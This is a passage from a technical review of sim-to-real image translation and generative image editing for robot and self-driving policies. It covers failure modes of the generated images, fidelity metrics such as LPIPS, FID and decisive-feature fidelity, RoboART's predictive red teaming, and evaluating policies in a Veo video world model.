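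CycleGAN, a common remedy, trains one network, G, to turn simulated images into realistic ones and another, F, to turn them back. It penalises the difference between F(G(x)) and the original image x. Deleting a can from the scene should increase this penalty, because F has to restore the can. But the penalty can stay low even when G changes the scene. G may encode a deleted can in faint pixel patterns that F decodes, or it may alter scenes in a consistent way that F reverses. Rao and colleagues still saw objects appear and disappear in CycleGAN's images, though less often than with a plain GAN.

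Real robot arms running policies trained only in simulation succeeded in 29% of grasps when the training images came from a plain GAN, worse than the 37% with random textures. With CycleGAN images, they succeeded in 61%. These figures combine the effects of missing objects and other image faults, so they don't measure how much missing objects alone reduced success.

A large dataset doesn't necessarily prevent errors in translated images. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (2024), a study of robot-assisted surgery, used about 279,000 real images and 109,000 simulated ones, but CycleGAN still produced inconsistent and spurious features. Two newer translation methods learned the task, but one didn't redraw the closed gripper properly.

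### Testing driving systems on edited images

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe an early automatic check for such faults in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*. They wanted to test driving systems in conditions that their simulator didn't offer, such as deserts and dust storms. Diffusion models changed only the camera images, while the simulator still controlled the physics.

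One study compared three ways of editing simulator images. In instruction editing, a model redraws the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". In inpainting, a mask from the simulator protects the road while the model repaints everything else. Inpainting with refinement adds a second pass over the whole image, guided by the original edges. People rated the refined images as the most realistic, but the second pass can move the road that the mask had protected.

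To check each edit, the researchers used a separate network to mark the road in the original and edited images, then scored how closely the two shapes matched, from 0 to 1. They discarded every edit that scored below 0.9, which removed about 48% of the instruction edits, 12% of the refined ones and less than 1% of the plain inpainted ones.

People then compared 108 edited images, half of which the check had accepted, with their originals. For 87 of the images, at least two thirds of the participants agreed on whether the edit was valid. They judged 23 of these edits invalid and 64 valid. The check had accepted 3 of the invalid edits and rejected 16 of the valid ones. The paper reports an error rate of 3%, which is 3 out of all 87 images. For someone relying on the check to catch bad images, the more useful figure is 3 out of 23, or 13%, although that is a small sample. Both figures exclude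 the 21 images on which people disagreed, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, which was too slow for long drives. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained CycleGAN networks to reproduce the edits in about 12 milliseconds. The human survey covered only the diffusion models' images, so the error rates it found may not apply to the faster networks.

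In 108 simulated drives with four lane-keeping systems, the edited images led to 519 lane departures and 81 collisions, or 600 failures in total. The simulator's own weather and lighting settings, which offer fewer variations, led to 31 failures. Instruction editing accounted for 411 of the 600, and its images also failed the check most often and looked least realistic to people. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead the driving systems, so some of the 600 failures probably resulted from flaws in the images and would not occur on a real road.

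They also tested InterFuser, a city-driving system with three cameras and lidar, in CARLA, and extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles when given the edited images, and did neither with the originals. The check compares shapes, so an edit that turned a red light green could pass. The inpainting step protected the lights, but the faster network redraws the whole image and could have changed their colour, which could explain some of the 25 violations.

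Despite these faults, further training on a mixture of original and edited images reduced the lane-keeping systems' errors by 35% on average in the simulator's own conditions.

### What an image leaves out

Even a perfect image can be paired with the wrong action, because the right action may depend on properties that a colour camera doesn't record, such as weight or friction. Majumdar and colleagues note that RoboART can't find weaknesses that involve changes that can't be seen, such as a heavier object that looks the same. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain from their tests because a slippery road may require different steering, but they kept "winter", which an image generator could easily draw as snow.

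The same reasoning applies to heat, though none of these studies tested it. A generator can paint a glowing ring on a stove, but the simulated stove stays cold unless a programmer gives it a temperature. Without one, nothing in the simulation trains the teacher to keep a plastic bowl away from the stove. A hot plate that doesn't glow also looks the same as a cold one in any image, real or generated.

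One study has measured how reflections affect a robot trained on edited images. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) trained policies to put a cup on a saucer, fold a towel and put a flower in a vase. When they replaced the wooden work surface with reflective steel, the success rate of a policy trained only on real recordings fell from 66.7% to 50.7%. A policy trained with half of those recordings replaced by edited ones succeeded 67.3% of the time on steel. Most of the gain came from folding the towel, while success with the flower rose only from 20% to 28%. Steel also differs from wood in colour, so reflections may not explain the whole drop.

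The reasons to expect errors with glare, motion blur, dirt and glass come from how the generators work. They learn largely from pictures that people chose to publish, which probably include few taken through a dirty lens. LucidSim copies pixels from one frame into the next six, so it doesn't add the blur that a camera on a trotting robot would produce. Glass is hard to represent because a depth map holds only one distance per pixel. A simulated glass door therefore appears in the map as either a solid wall or an open doorway, and the generator may draw it that way. A robot trained on images of the open doorway could drive into a real glass door.

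### Filters, protected pixels and real images

The simplest safeguard is to reject bad images. For every edit, Majumdar and colleagues generate four versions. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, then picks the best one, or rejects all four if none follows the instruction. This catches edits that ignored the instruction, but the researchers still list unchanged shadows and mismatched cameras among the system's limitations.

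Such models also make basic mistakes when judging video. In *RoboWorld*, GPT-4o gave success or near-success scores to videos in which the scene had hardly changed. A narrower question may work better. *RoboProbe* (2026) asks a model only whether any object appears from nowhere or is duplicated, and requires it to name the object and the frame. The question covers the whole scene, including objects the robot never touches. *RoboProbe* tells the model to ignore shadows, reflections and lighting changes, so faults in those need a separate test.

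Another approach penalises the generator during training for changing things that matter. Rao and colleagues used the robot's estimate of future reward, Q(s, a), for action a in image s, and penalised the generator if translating an image changed this estimate. Grasping success was 70%, compared with 61% for CycleGAN. However, the method protects only what affects the reward. If the reward depends only on successful grasps, the generator could delete a person's hand from the edge of the bin with little or no penalty. The researchers also had to watch for a collapse in which the network gave every image the same value, which avoids the penalty without preserving anything.

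*RetinaGAN* (Ho, Rao and colleagues, 2020) penalised the generator when an object detector found different objects before and after translation. Over 90 real grasps per policy, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with RetinaGAN and 67.8% with CycleGAN. The detector was trained on pictures of rubbish and of objects on desks, so it might not detect that the generator had removed a person. But the same detector also worked for a door-opening task in very different surroundings, where the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This suggests the method may preserve more than the objects the detector was trained to recognise.

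Augmentron copies the robot and the task's objects pixel by pixel from the original recording instead of redrawing them. A language model uses the task description to select which objects to copy. All cameras share one generated background, which prevents mismatches between views. Augmentron recovers the original background by taking each pixel's median colour over many frames, which removes anything that only passes through the scene.

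That last step could erase the event a safety developer wants to keep. If somebody reaches across the table during a recording and the operator stops the arm, the hand would probably vanish unless the task description mentions it. The edited example would then show an arm stopping for no visible reason.

Filters can also remove hazards from the training set without creating any wrong examples. If 1% of the original images show a half-hidden person, and a filter rejects 60% of those but only 5% of ordinary images, their share falls to about 0.4%. *HaWMPO* (2026) keeps faulty videos but reduces the reward for those that a second model scores as hallucinated. Success was 8.0 to 11.6 points higher than without the scoring model on one set of tasks, and about 2 points higher on another. But if video models fail most often around contact and people, lowering the reward for faulty videos also means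 the policy learns less about both.

Mixing in real images limits the damage from undetected errors in generated images. Tandon and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed and replaced half of the real recordings with edited versions. Success rose from 66.7% to 76.7% in the original setting and from 18.0% to 45.3% with unfamiliar clutter on the table. A policy trained on two-thirds edited data succeeded more often with clutter (50.7%) but less often in the original setting (68.0%). It also had three times as much data and a different training schedule, so the comparison doesn't show which mixture is best.

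Their results also bear on whether the benefit comes from realism, which the iw.hub trials left open. Covering the background with simple distortions such as noise, while leaving the robot and its objects untouched, gave 52.0% success in cluttered scenes. RoboEngine, an existing generative editing method, gave 53.3%, and Augmentron gave 66.0% with 50% more data. Much of the benefit may therefore come from variety, which a developer can get without a generator that invents things.

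Real images correct a wrong pairing only if they show the hazard involved. In the warehouse example, if 100,000 real frames were added and ten of them showed a person in the robot's path, the robot's average speed towards a visible person would still be 0.51 metres per second. Lowering it to 0.1 would take nearly 8,000 more frames in which the robot stops for someone.

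## Measuring whether a policy reads real and generated images alike

A generated image can contain every object in the right place and still lead a policy to a different decision, or to the same decision for a different reason. Suppose a car's steering network receives a photograph of a pedestrian in the road and turns 20 degrees left because of the pedestrian. In a generated copy that looks much the same, the pedestrian's coat blends into the wall behind, and the network makes the same turn because of a road sign. *Quantifying Fidelity*, by Safaei and colleagues, uses a similar example. A developer who tested the car on the generated image would conclude that it avoids pedestrians, although the pedestrian had no effect on the steering.

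### What LPIPS and FID compare

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different two images look to a person. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, pass both images through a network that has learned to classify photographs and compare its internal signals:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1/(H_l W_l)) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (ŷ_{l,hw} − ŷ⁰_{l,hw})‖²

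Here ŷ and ŷ⁰ are the signals for the two images at layer l and position (h, w), scaled to the same length. H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width, and w_l sets how much each type of signal counts. To choose these weights, the researchers showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. Before this tuning, classification networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time. Older formulas matched them about 63% of the time, and people matched one another's choices 74% of the time.

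LPIPS is therefore a fairly good model of how people judge blur, texture and colour. Zhang, Isola and colleagues chose small patches partly to reduce the influence of the picture's meaning on people's answers. This is a drawback for safety, as is the way LPIPS averages over positions. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall covers about 0.2% of a 1,248 by 376 pixel image, the size used in several of the driving studies below, so erasing that pedestrian may change the score less than a slight change in the colour of the road.

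FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares whole collections of images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, run the real and generated images through a classification network called Inception. They summarise each collection's signals by a mean and a covariance, which describes how the signals vary together, and compute

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C C_w)^½)

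where m and C describe the generated images, m_w and C_w the real ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The score rose steadily as the researchers added noise, blur or black rectangles, so it does detect general damage. But it never compares a generated image with its own original. If a generator erased a pedestrian from one frame and painted a similar one into another, FID could stay almost the same while both frames became wrong.

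### Do these scores predict a network's behaviour?

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compared 13 image scores with the behaviour of two driving networks. They used CycleGAN and a related generator, pix2pix, to make simulated driving images look real. FID correlated at 0.24 with the errors of a vehicle detector and at 0.64 with those of a lane-keeping network, and they list neither correlation as statistically significant. The correlation for a simpler relative of LPIPS never exceeded 0.30 on either task.

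Some scores correlated with errors in the wrong direction. PSNR measures pixel differences and is higher for closer matches. On pix2pix images, higher PSNR went with larger vehicle-detection errors (correlations of 0.30 to 0.35), but on CycleGAN images it went with smaller lane-keeping errors (−0.33 to −0.45). A score that compared only the outlines of vehicles, or only the road for lane keeping, was more dependable. It correlated with errors in the expected direction for both tasks and both generators (0.15 to 0.57).

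Two other studies give more support to the general-purpose scores. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess and colleagues, 2024) tested object detectors on real photographs and on copies rendered by a neural radiance field, a network that learns a 3D scene from pictures. It found that LPIPS and FID were strong indicators of the gap between the two. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compares world models for robots using 324,000 annotated runs. Measures of visual fidelity correlated at 0.78 with a score for how well each model worked for evaluating policies in closed loop, where the policy's actions determine the next image.

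These findings are probably compatible. In the worst renderings that Lindström and colleagues show, a detector missed even nearby cars, and almost any score would register damage that severe. A general score can rank generators well when quality varies this much, yet be nearly useless for choosing between two good images that differ in one small object. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) adds that LPIPS and a video counterpart of FID can reward realism without testing whether contacts are correct or objects persist. The scores are useful for rejecting a bad generator, but a good score is weak evidence that a policy will respond correctly to a particular hazard.

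### Five levels of fidelity

A more direct approach is to run the policy's own network on both images. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) defines four levels of fidelity, and Safaei and colleagues added a fifth, decisive-feature fidelity, in December 2025. All five start from a scenario description SD, such as "a pedestrian ahead on a wet road". RW(SD) is the set of all real images that fit the description. A synthetic image x_s has fidelity at a given level if at least one real image x_r in RW(SD) meets that level's condition in the table. F is the network, each D is a distance and each ε is the largest distance the developer will accept.

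| Level | Condition | The pedestrian and the road sign |
|---|---|---|
| Input | D_in(x_s, x_r) ≤ ε_in | Can pass, because the images look alike |
| Latent feature | D_lf(F^ℓ(x_s), F^ℓ(x_r)) ≤ ε_lf for every chosen layer ℓ | Can pass, because most internal signals describe the rest of the street |
| Output value | D_out(F(x_s), F(x_r)) ≤ ε_out | Passes, because both angles are 20 degrees |
| Safety-aware | sia(inter(x_s, F, SD)) = sia(inter(x_r, F, SD)) | Passes if the network reports only an angle; fails if it also reports the pedestrian in the real image alone |
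| Decisive feature | D(H(F(x_s)), H(F(x_r))) ≤ ε_dff | Should fail, because different parts of the image cause the turn |

In the safety-aware condition, *inter* converts the network's output into a list of what it detected, and *sia* keeps only the items that matter for safety. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency-braking system and two cars ahead, one near and one far. The condition holds if the results for the real and synthetic images differ only for the far car. It fails if the network misses both cars in the real image but only the far one in the synthetic image, because a test on the synthetic image would not reveal the dangerous mistake of missing the near car.

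The safety-aware condition also holds if the network misses a nearby pedestrian in both the real and the generated image. That makes sense for testing, which aims to reproduce the network's real mistakes, including dangerous ones. But meeting the condition does not mean that the network is safe or that the generated image is suitable for training.

Cheng and colleagues also prove when similar images guarantee similar outputs. Suppose the network's output changes by less than ε_out whenever its input changes by less than ε_r. If a synthetic image is within ε_r of a real one, their outputs must agree to within ε_out. Beyond that distance there is no guarantee, however realistic the image looks to a person. ε_r is often very small for neural networks, and researchers can build *adversarial examples*, images with changes too faint for people to see that completely alter a network's answer. A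 generator isn't trained to make such changes, but nothing in its training prevents them.

To test the safety-aware measure, Cheng and colleagues took 90 photographs from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, and made several synthetic versions of each. They counted the nearby objects that a detector found in only one image of each real and synthetic pair. With Faster R-CNN, a common detector, the best settings gave 215 disagreements for images based on the CARLA simulator and 592 for images that ControlNet generated from depth maps. The depth-map images also did worst with the other two detectors. Adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness helped a little, but the best settings differed between detectors, and sometimes between the safety-aware measure and plain output fidelity. An image set that suits one policy may therefore be a poor test for another.

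### Finding the evidence behind a decision

Decisive-feature fidelity requires a map H(F(x)) of the parts of an image that the output depends on. Safaei and colleagues estimate it with a *counterfactual* method, which looks for a small change that would have led to a different output:

1. Keep the network fixed and choose one image, real or synthetic.
2. Search for the smallest mask m* such that repainting the pixels under it changes the network's output. A separate model fills in the masked area with plausible content.
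3. Repeat the search from K random starting points, or seeds, and average the masks: H(F(x)) = (1/K) Σ_k m*(x; ζ_k), where ζ_k is the k-th seed.
4. Average the result within each cell of a 16-by-16 grid.
5. Do the same for the other image, then take the mean squared difference between the two grids: D = (1/256) Σ_p (M_r,p − M_s,p)², where M_r,p and M_s,p are the values in cell p.

The smallest effective change should be painting over the pedestrian in the real photograph and the sign in the synthetic image. The two grids then have high values in different cells even though the steering angles agree.

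Safaei and colleagues set two limits on acceptable distances, the 90th and 95th percentiles of the distances in a calibration set. For the steering network these are 0.064 and 0.087. Suppose the mask switches completely from a pedestrian filling four cells of the grid to a sign filling four others, with values of 1 on the object and 0 everywhere else. The distance is then 8/256, or 0.031, which is below both limits, although a pedestrian filling four cells, a sixty-fourth of the image, would be fairly prominent. A percentile shows only whether a pair is unusual compared with the other pairs, so even a complete switch can fall well within the normal range.

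### The driving experiment

Safaei and colleagues tested the measure on 2,126 pairs of images, each a KITTI photograph and the matching frame from Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives in computer graphics along the same camera path. They applied it to three fixed systems: a network that predicts a steering angle, and the two parts of a network called YOLOP that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. They used 1,701 pairs to set the limits and reported results on the other 425.

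They then calculated how closely output agreement tracked decisive-feature distance, using Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the images under each measure. If both measures ranked the images identically from most to least agreement, the correlation would be −1, because greater agreement means a higher output score but a smaller distance.

| System | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
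|---|---|---|
| Steering | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Drivable area | −0.09 | −0.28 to 0.11 |
| Lane lines | 0.13 | −0.08 to 0.33 |

Only the steering correlation differs clearly from zero, and it is weak. Similar outputs for two images are therefore a poor guide to the measured distance between the evidence the system uses for each. The synthetic images in this comparison were the original Virtual KITTI 2 frames, which are rendered, so the correlations don't directly describe generated images.

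Random error could also explain the weak correlations, because the search for a mask is partly random and a measure with a lot of random error correlates weakly with everything. Averaging over seeds reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the correlations alone cannot show how often a system relied on the wrong evidence.

The paper's most striking example has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it is a single pair of images. Tuning an image generator to match the drivable-area outputs for that pair cut the output error by 74%, from 0.0172 to 0.0044, but raised the decisive-feature distance by 16%, from 0.541 to 0.630. This shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. Including the decisive-feature distance in the tuning gave the same output error and a distance of 0.577, which was still worse than before any tuning.

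### Tuning the generator

Safaei and colleagues also used the distance to adjust a diffusion-based generator across the whole dataset. A small network, the calibrator, chose settings such as the strength of ControlNet, the influence of the text prompt, and the contrast and blur. It learned by minimising

L = L_recon + β L_OV + λ L_DFF

where L_recon is the difference between the images, L_OV the difference between the outputs, L_DFF the decisive-feature distance, and β and λ set the balance. The steering, drivable-area and lane-line networks themselves stayed fixed.

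On the held-back pairs, the distance fell by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for the drivable area and 0.008 for lane lines. Output agreement rose by 0.18 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the researchers had feared it would fall and had set limits on the loss in advance. Image similarity also improved. It is less clear that the decisive-feature term caused these improvements, because the calibrator also optimised images and outputs directly. For lane lines, tuning on outputs alone reduced the distance slightly more.

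A stricter test eleven months later did not reproduce the benefit. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) retrained ten ControlNet generators. One learned only to reproduce the target images, while the other nine were also guided by outputs or decisive features. On 96 pairs, none of the guided generators significantly reduced the decisive-feature distance compared with the unguided one, and the most favourable differences were at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The team had also changed both the tuning method and the test, so they could not tell why the result differed.

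Three of the ten generators, all tuned for the steering network, produced images so poor that the team classed them as failures. Yet for the drivable-area system, one of these had the highest output agreement of all, at 0.58, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary generator. The decisive-feature distance for that system was also nearly the same for the two generators, at 1.58 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.50 × 10⁻⁴, but plain pixel error was about three times as high for the failed one. This is a good reason to require several kinds of fidelity at once, as *Quantifying Fidelity* does by accepting an image only if it passes the input, output and decisive-feature tests.

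The retest supported the earlier finding that output agreement and decisive-feature distance are largely unrelated. On 60 pairs from two scenes that the generators had not trained on, the correlations were −0.07, −0.05 and −0.02. Safaei and colleagues also looked for cases in which the image and output seemed faithful but the evidence did not match, and found 426 among 2,880 combinations of image and system (15%). They identified these cases by ranking the images against one another, so the 15% is not an estimate of how often a system makes a dangerous mistake.

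### How far to trust the maps

The 2026 retest used a different counterfactual method. It changes the pixels directly instead of masking and repainting them, and looks for a new image x′ that makes

(s(x′) − s_target)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′)

as small as possible. Here s is a single number summarising the output, such as the steering value. The w term keeps the change small, and TV penalises speckled, uneven images. The map is then the size of the change at each pixel. In a constructed test with a known, planted cause, this method detected the difference in evidence while output agreement missed it, so the maps are not pure noise. But when the researchers compared the results with those of a second explanation method, the rankings of the ten generators agreed only for the drivable area. For steering and lane lines, they advise against using the distance to rank generators at all.

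A map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) labels each cell of the grid with one of 19 categories, such as road, person or traffic sign, and averages the map over the cells in each category. In the running example, the average should fall for "person" and rise for "traffic sign" in the synthetic image. Across the Virtual KITTI 2 images, the steering network relied more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings, than it did in the photographs. A developer can act on this, for instance by checking how the simulator draws the sky.

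The steering result needs caution, however, because its maps may not show what would change the decision. In a check of 50 synthetic images, the search for a counterfactual typically ended 0.40 away from the target steering value, well outside the 0.08 margin used to judge convergence. The searches for the other two systems came much closer to their targets.

The grid is also coarse for small hazards. On an image 1,248 pixels wide, each cell is 78 pixels across, and the labelling method uses the label at one point in each cell instead of combining all the labels there. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide would fall between the sampled points about three times out of four, and no cell would then be labelled as a pedestrian.

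All three studies compare single frames and the system never drives, so they don't show how small steering errors build up on the road. They also come from largely the same group of researchers, and the tested systems process images for cars instead of controlling robots. The calculation would work just as well for a policy like LucidSim's, but none of these studies includes one.

### Hazards without a matching photograph

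Any measure that compares a synthetic image with its real counterpart requires a matching real photograph. If the collection of photographs is incomplete, the closest one available may be further away than the closest possible one. Cheng and colleagues point out that the measured input or output distance is therefore a cautious estimate, which can be too large but not too small. If the collection has no photograph of the hazard, there is no distance to measure. Such gaps are common even for ordinary pedestrians. Lambertenghi and Stocco limited their detection test to vehicles because the matched KITTI images contained so few people and bicycles. Lindström and colleagues note the same problem when a simulated car leaves the recorded path, because no camera captured the view from there.

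Developers can measure fidelity in common scenes and assume that it carries over to rare ones. Cheng and colleagues call this assumption crucial but had not yet tested it. They also tried comparing photographs with generated images that did not match them exactly. ChatGPT described each photograph, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a new picture from the description. They could not control the number or position of vehicles, so they could not compare the images object by object. Instead, they compared how often a detector missed nearby objects in each set, which cannot show whether it missed the same ones.

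For scenes with added hazards, Safaei and colleagues suggest checking whether the evidence stays consistent as the scene changes in controlled ways. A developer could generate the street with and without the pedestrian, leaving the sign in place. If the car turns in both versions, the pedestrian is not the cause. This test requires no photograph and would expose the error in the running example. But because the pedestrians are all generated, a policy could pass by recognising some quirk in how the generator draws people. Anomaly detection in a policy's internal features also works without a matched image, but it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than decisions made for the wrong reasons.

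Some of the missing photographs may be easier to get than they seem, because these measures use still images and nobody has to step in front of a moving machine. A person can stand, crouch or reach towards a parked robot while its camera records, and the developer can then recreate each position in the simulator. A mannequin could stand in for a child or for someone lying on the floor. These pairs of real and generated images would lack motion blur and would not show how the policy behaves at speed, but they would allow a direct comparison of the evidence it uses for real and generated people. The developer should set a separate pass limit for these pairs and report their results separately, because a high pass rate on a mixed set with few people in it could hide failures on the images that show people.

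## Searching for unsafe behaviour in generated scenes

Fidelity measures compare single images without running the policy. A search for unsafe behaviour puts the policy in many artificial situations and records where it fails, or predicts where it would. This lets developers test situations they couldn't stage safely, such as a hand lying next to the object a robot is about to grab. A search can raise false alarms, which are failures that wouldn't happen on the real robot, and it can miss failures that would. Researchers have mostly checked for false alarms.

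### An early test on a model car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran the same tests on a small self-driving car and its digital twin to find out whether simulated failures recur on hardware. The car, a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car kit, drove around an 11-metre track at up to 1.4 metres per second. The researchers trained three existing lane-keeping networks, each once on images from the real track and once on images from the simulator, and checked that all six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

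They then disturbed the camera images on 642 laps, half in the simulator and half on the real track. On most laps they added ordinary faults such as blur, noise or a change in brightness, at five strengths. On the rest they added an adversarial pattern, computed to push the steering to one side. The table shows the combined results for the three networks. A failure means the car left the road, and a severe failure means it couldn't get back.

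| Disturbance | Laps in each world | Failures, simulated | Failures, real | Severe failures, simulated | Severe failures, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ordinary faults | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |
| Blur only | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Contrast, brightness and saturation only | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Lower resolution only | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 | 28 | 22 |

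For ordinary faults, the two totals were close, at 197 and 206. But the simulator produced too few failures when the contrast, brightness or saturation changed, and too many when the resolution dropped. Its failures were also milder, since the simulated car often got back on the road where the real one did not. Stocco and colleagues conclude that simulated attacks with adversarial patterns, by contrast, overestimate the number of real failures, probably because clean simulated images are easier to manipulate than noisy real ones.

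Part of the difference may come from the networks, because the simulated and real cars ran versions trained on different images. The researchers also added the disturbances by computer both in simulation and on the real track, so the real car never drove through real fog, and there was nobody on the track to avoid. Even so, the experiment shows that one simulator can underestimate some failures and overestimate others. As with LucidSim's reconstructed test scenes, no single correction would fix both errors.

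### Predicting failures from edited photographs

RoboART, which Google DeepMind introduced in February 2025, doesn't simulate the robot's movements at all. It edits the first camera frame of an ordinary run, for example by adding a person, and checks whether the result looks unusual to the policy. Majumdar and colleagues call this predictive red teaming, after the practice of having a team play the enemy to find the weaknesses in a plan. It works as follows:

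1. Measure the policy's success rate R on the real robot in ordinary conditions.
2. Run a large set of ordinary first frames through the policy and store its internal features φ(o) for each frame o.
3. Give any new frame an anomaly score s(o), which is its average distance from the k most similar stored frames. The distance between two frames is 1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖‖φ(oᵢ)‖), which is zero when their features point in the same direction.
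4. Score n more ordinary frames that the policy did not train on, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)R⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. For each change of interest, edit 100 first frames according to a written instruction and discard the bad edits.
6. Predict that the success rate after the change will equal the share of edited frames with a score no higher than τ.

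Step 4 uses *conformal prediction*, a method that sets a threshold from the ranking of past scores. If the policy succeeds 65% of the time and there are 99 extra frames, the threshold is the 65th lowest of their scores. The score of a new ordinary frame from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them, and 35 of those positions are above the threshold. The detector will therefore flag about 35% of ordinary frames, which matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. If it flags 90 of the 100 frames edited to show a different table, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10% with that table.

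The guarantee covers only ordinary frames. No theorem links an unusual frame to a failed run, and the frames the detector flags in ordinary conditions may not be the ones where the policy fails. Majumdar and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis and test it on hardware.

The threshold is also harder to set for a very reliable policy. With a success rate of 99.9%, position ⌈(n + 1)R⌉ exists only if there are at least 999 extra frames, so a developer looking for rare accidents would need far more ordinary data than one studying a policy that fails a third of the time.

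### What RoboART predicted correctly

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to grasp objects on a table, using one camera overhead and another on its wrist. Majumdar and colleagues used more than 3,000 automatically collected demonstrations to train two policies, an ordinary diffusion policy and a hybrid that could also hand over longer movements to a motion planner. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time.

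They made twelve changes to the scene: red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue table covering; an added black bin, white bin, laptop or candle; a person near the table; and a different table height. They ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for more than 500 real trials in total.

For the hybrid policy, the rank correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.8, and the average error was 0.10. For the ordinary policy, the figures were 0.7 and 0.19. The researchers say errors of this size are roughly what noise would produce, because 20 trials give only an imprecise estimate of the real rate. Random variation over 20 trials would produce an average error of about 0.09 even if every prediction were exactly right, so their description is fair for the hybrid policy but generous for the ordinary one.

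Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing near the table hardly affected it. This difference would have been hard to guess, since the policy had practised with objects in many positions but never with a person so close, but RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more.

The result with the person is a good sign for task success but could be a bad one for safety. The trials scored whether the arm grasped the object, not how close it came to the person. A policy that had learned to ignore people would probably grasp just as well with someone standing there. Its internal features would hardly change when an editor added a person to the image, so RoboART would correctly predict no drop in task success, even though that policy might be the one most likely to hit somebody.

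A detector built from the policy's own features is good at finding changes that confuse the policy, but poor at finding hazards that the policy itself misses.

RoboART also examines only the first frame, so it can't find a problem that starts when somebody reaches across the table halfway through the run. The developer must think of each change in advance. Majumdar and colleagues suggest extending the search in rounds by trying changes similar to those with the worst predicted results.

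To see how much of the error came from the editing, they repeated the predictions with real first frames from the changed scenes. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8, and the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, so real images gave no clear improvement. But they had only about 20 real frames for each change, against 100 edited ones, so the comparison is noisy and the visual faults in the edits may matter more than it suggests.

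The predictions helped improve the policy. The hybrid policy was predicted to do worst under blue lighting, on a blue table and at a different table height. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of these conditions and continued training, with one new example for every four old ones. Success rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in these conditions, and to between two and five times in red and green light and on red and green tables, where they had collected no new demonstrations.

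### Running a policy inside a video model

In December 2025, Google DeepMind used its video model Veo to simulate whole robot runs rather than just the first frame. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* describes how the researchers fine-tuned Veo 2, a text-to-video model, on recordings of robots. The fine-tuned model receives the current camera images and the robot arms' next positions, and generates the frames that should follow.

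The robot, a two-armed ALOHA 2, has an overhead camera, a side camera and one camera on each wrist. The researchers tiled the four pictures into one frame so that Veo generates them together and can keep them consistent. The policy receives the frame and plans about a second of movement, Veo generates the result, and the policy plans again from there. Each run lasts eight seconds, and then a person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

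The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. They tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model called Gemini Robotics On-Device. In ordinary scenes, each version tried 80 combinations of scene and instruction across five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in the pocket of a lunch bag. Some instructions contained typos or were in Spanish.

The success rates in the videos rose and fell with the real ones, but they were lower than the real ones overall. The researchers therefore looked at whether Veo put the policies in the right order, using a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

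MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[(Pᵢ < Pⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)]

Here n is the number of policies, Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and Pᵢ is its predicted rate. The last factor is 1 if the predictions put policies i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy it is wrongly ordered with, then averages these values over all the policies. A score of 0 means a perfect ranking.

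For example, suppose three policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real | Predicted | Worst ranking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Y | 60% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Z | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |

The predictions wrongly rank Z above Y. The real difference between them is 0.10, so MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07. If the predictions had swapped X and Y instead, the two mistakes would each have been 0.30 and MMRV would have been 0.20. Confusing two similar policies therefore raises MMRV less than confusing a good policy with a mediocre one. Every prediction in the table is too low, but this does not affect MMRV.

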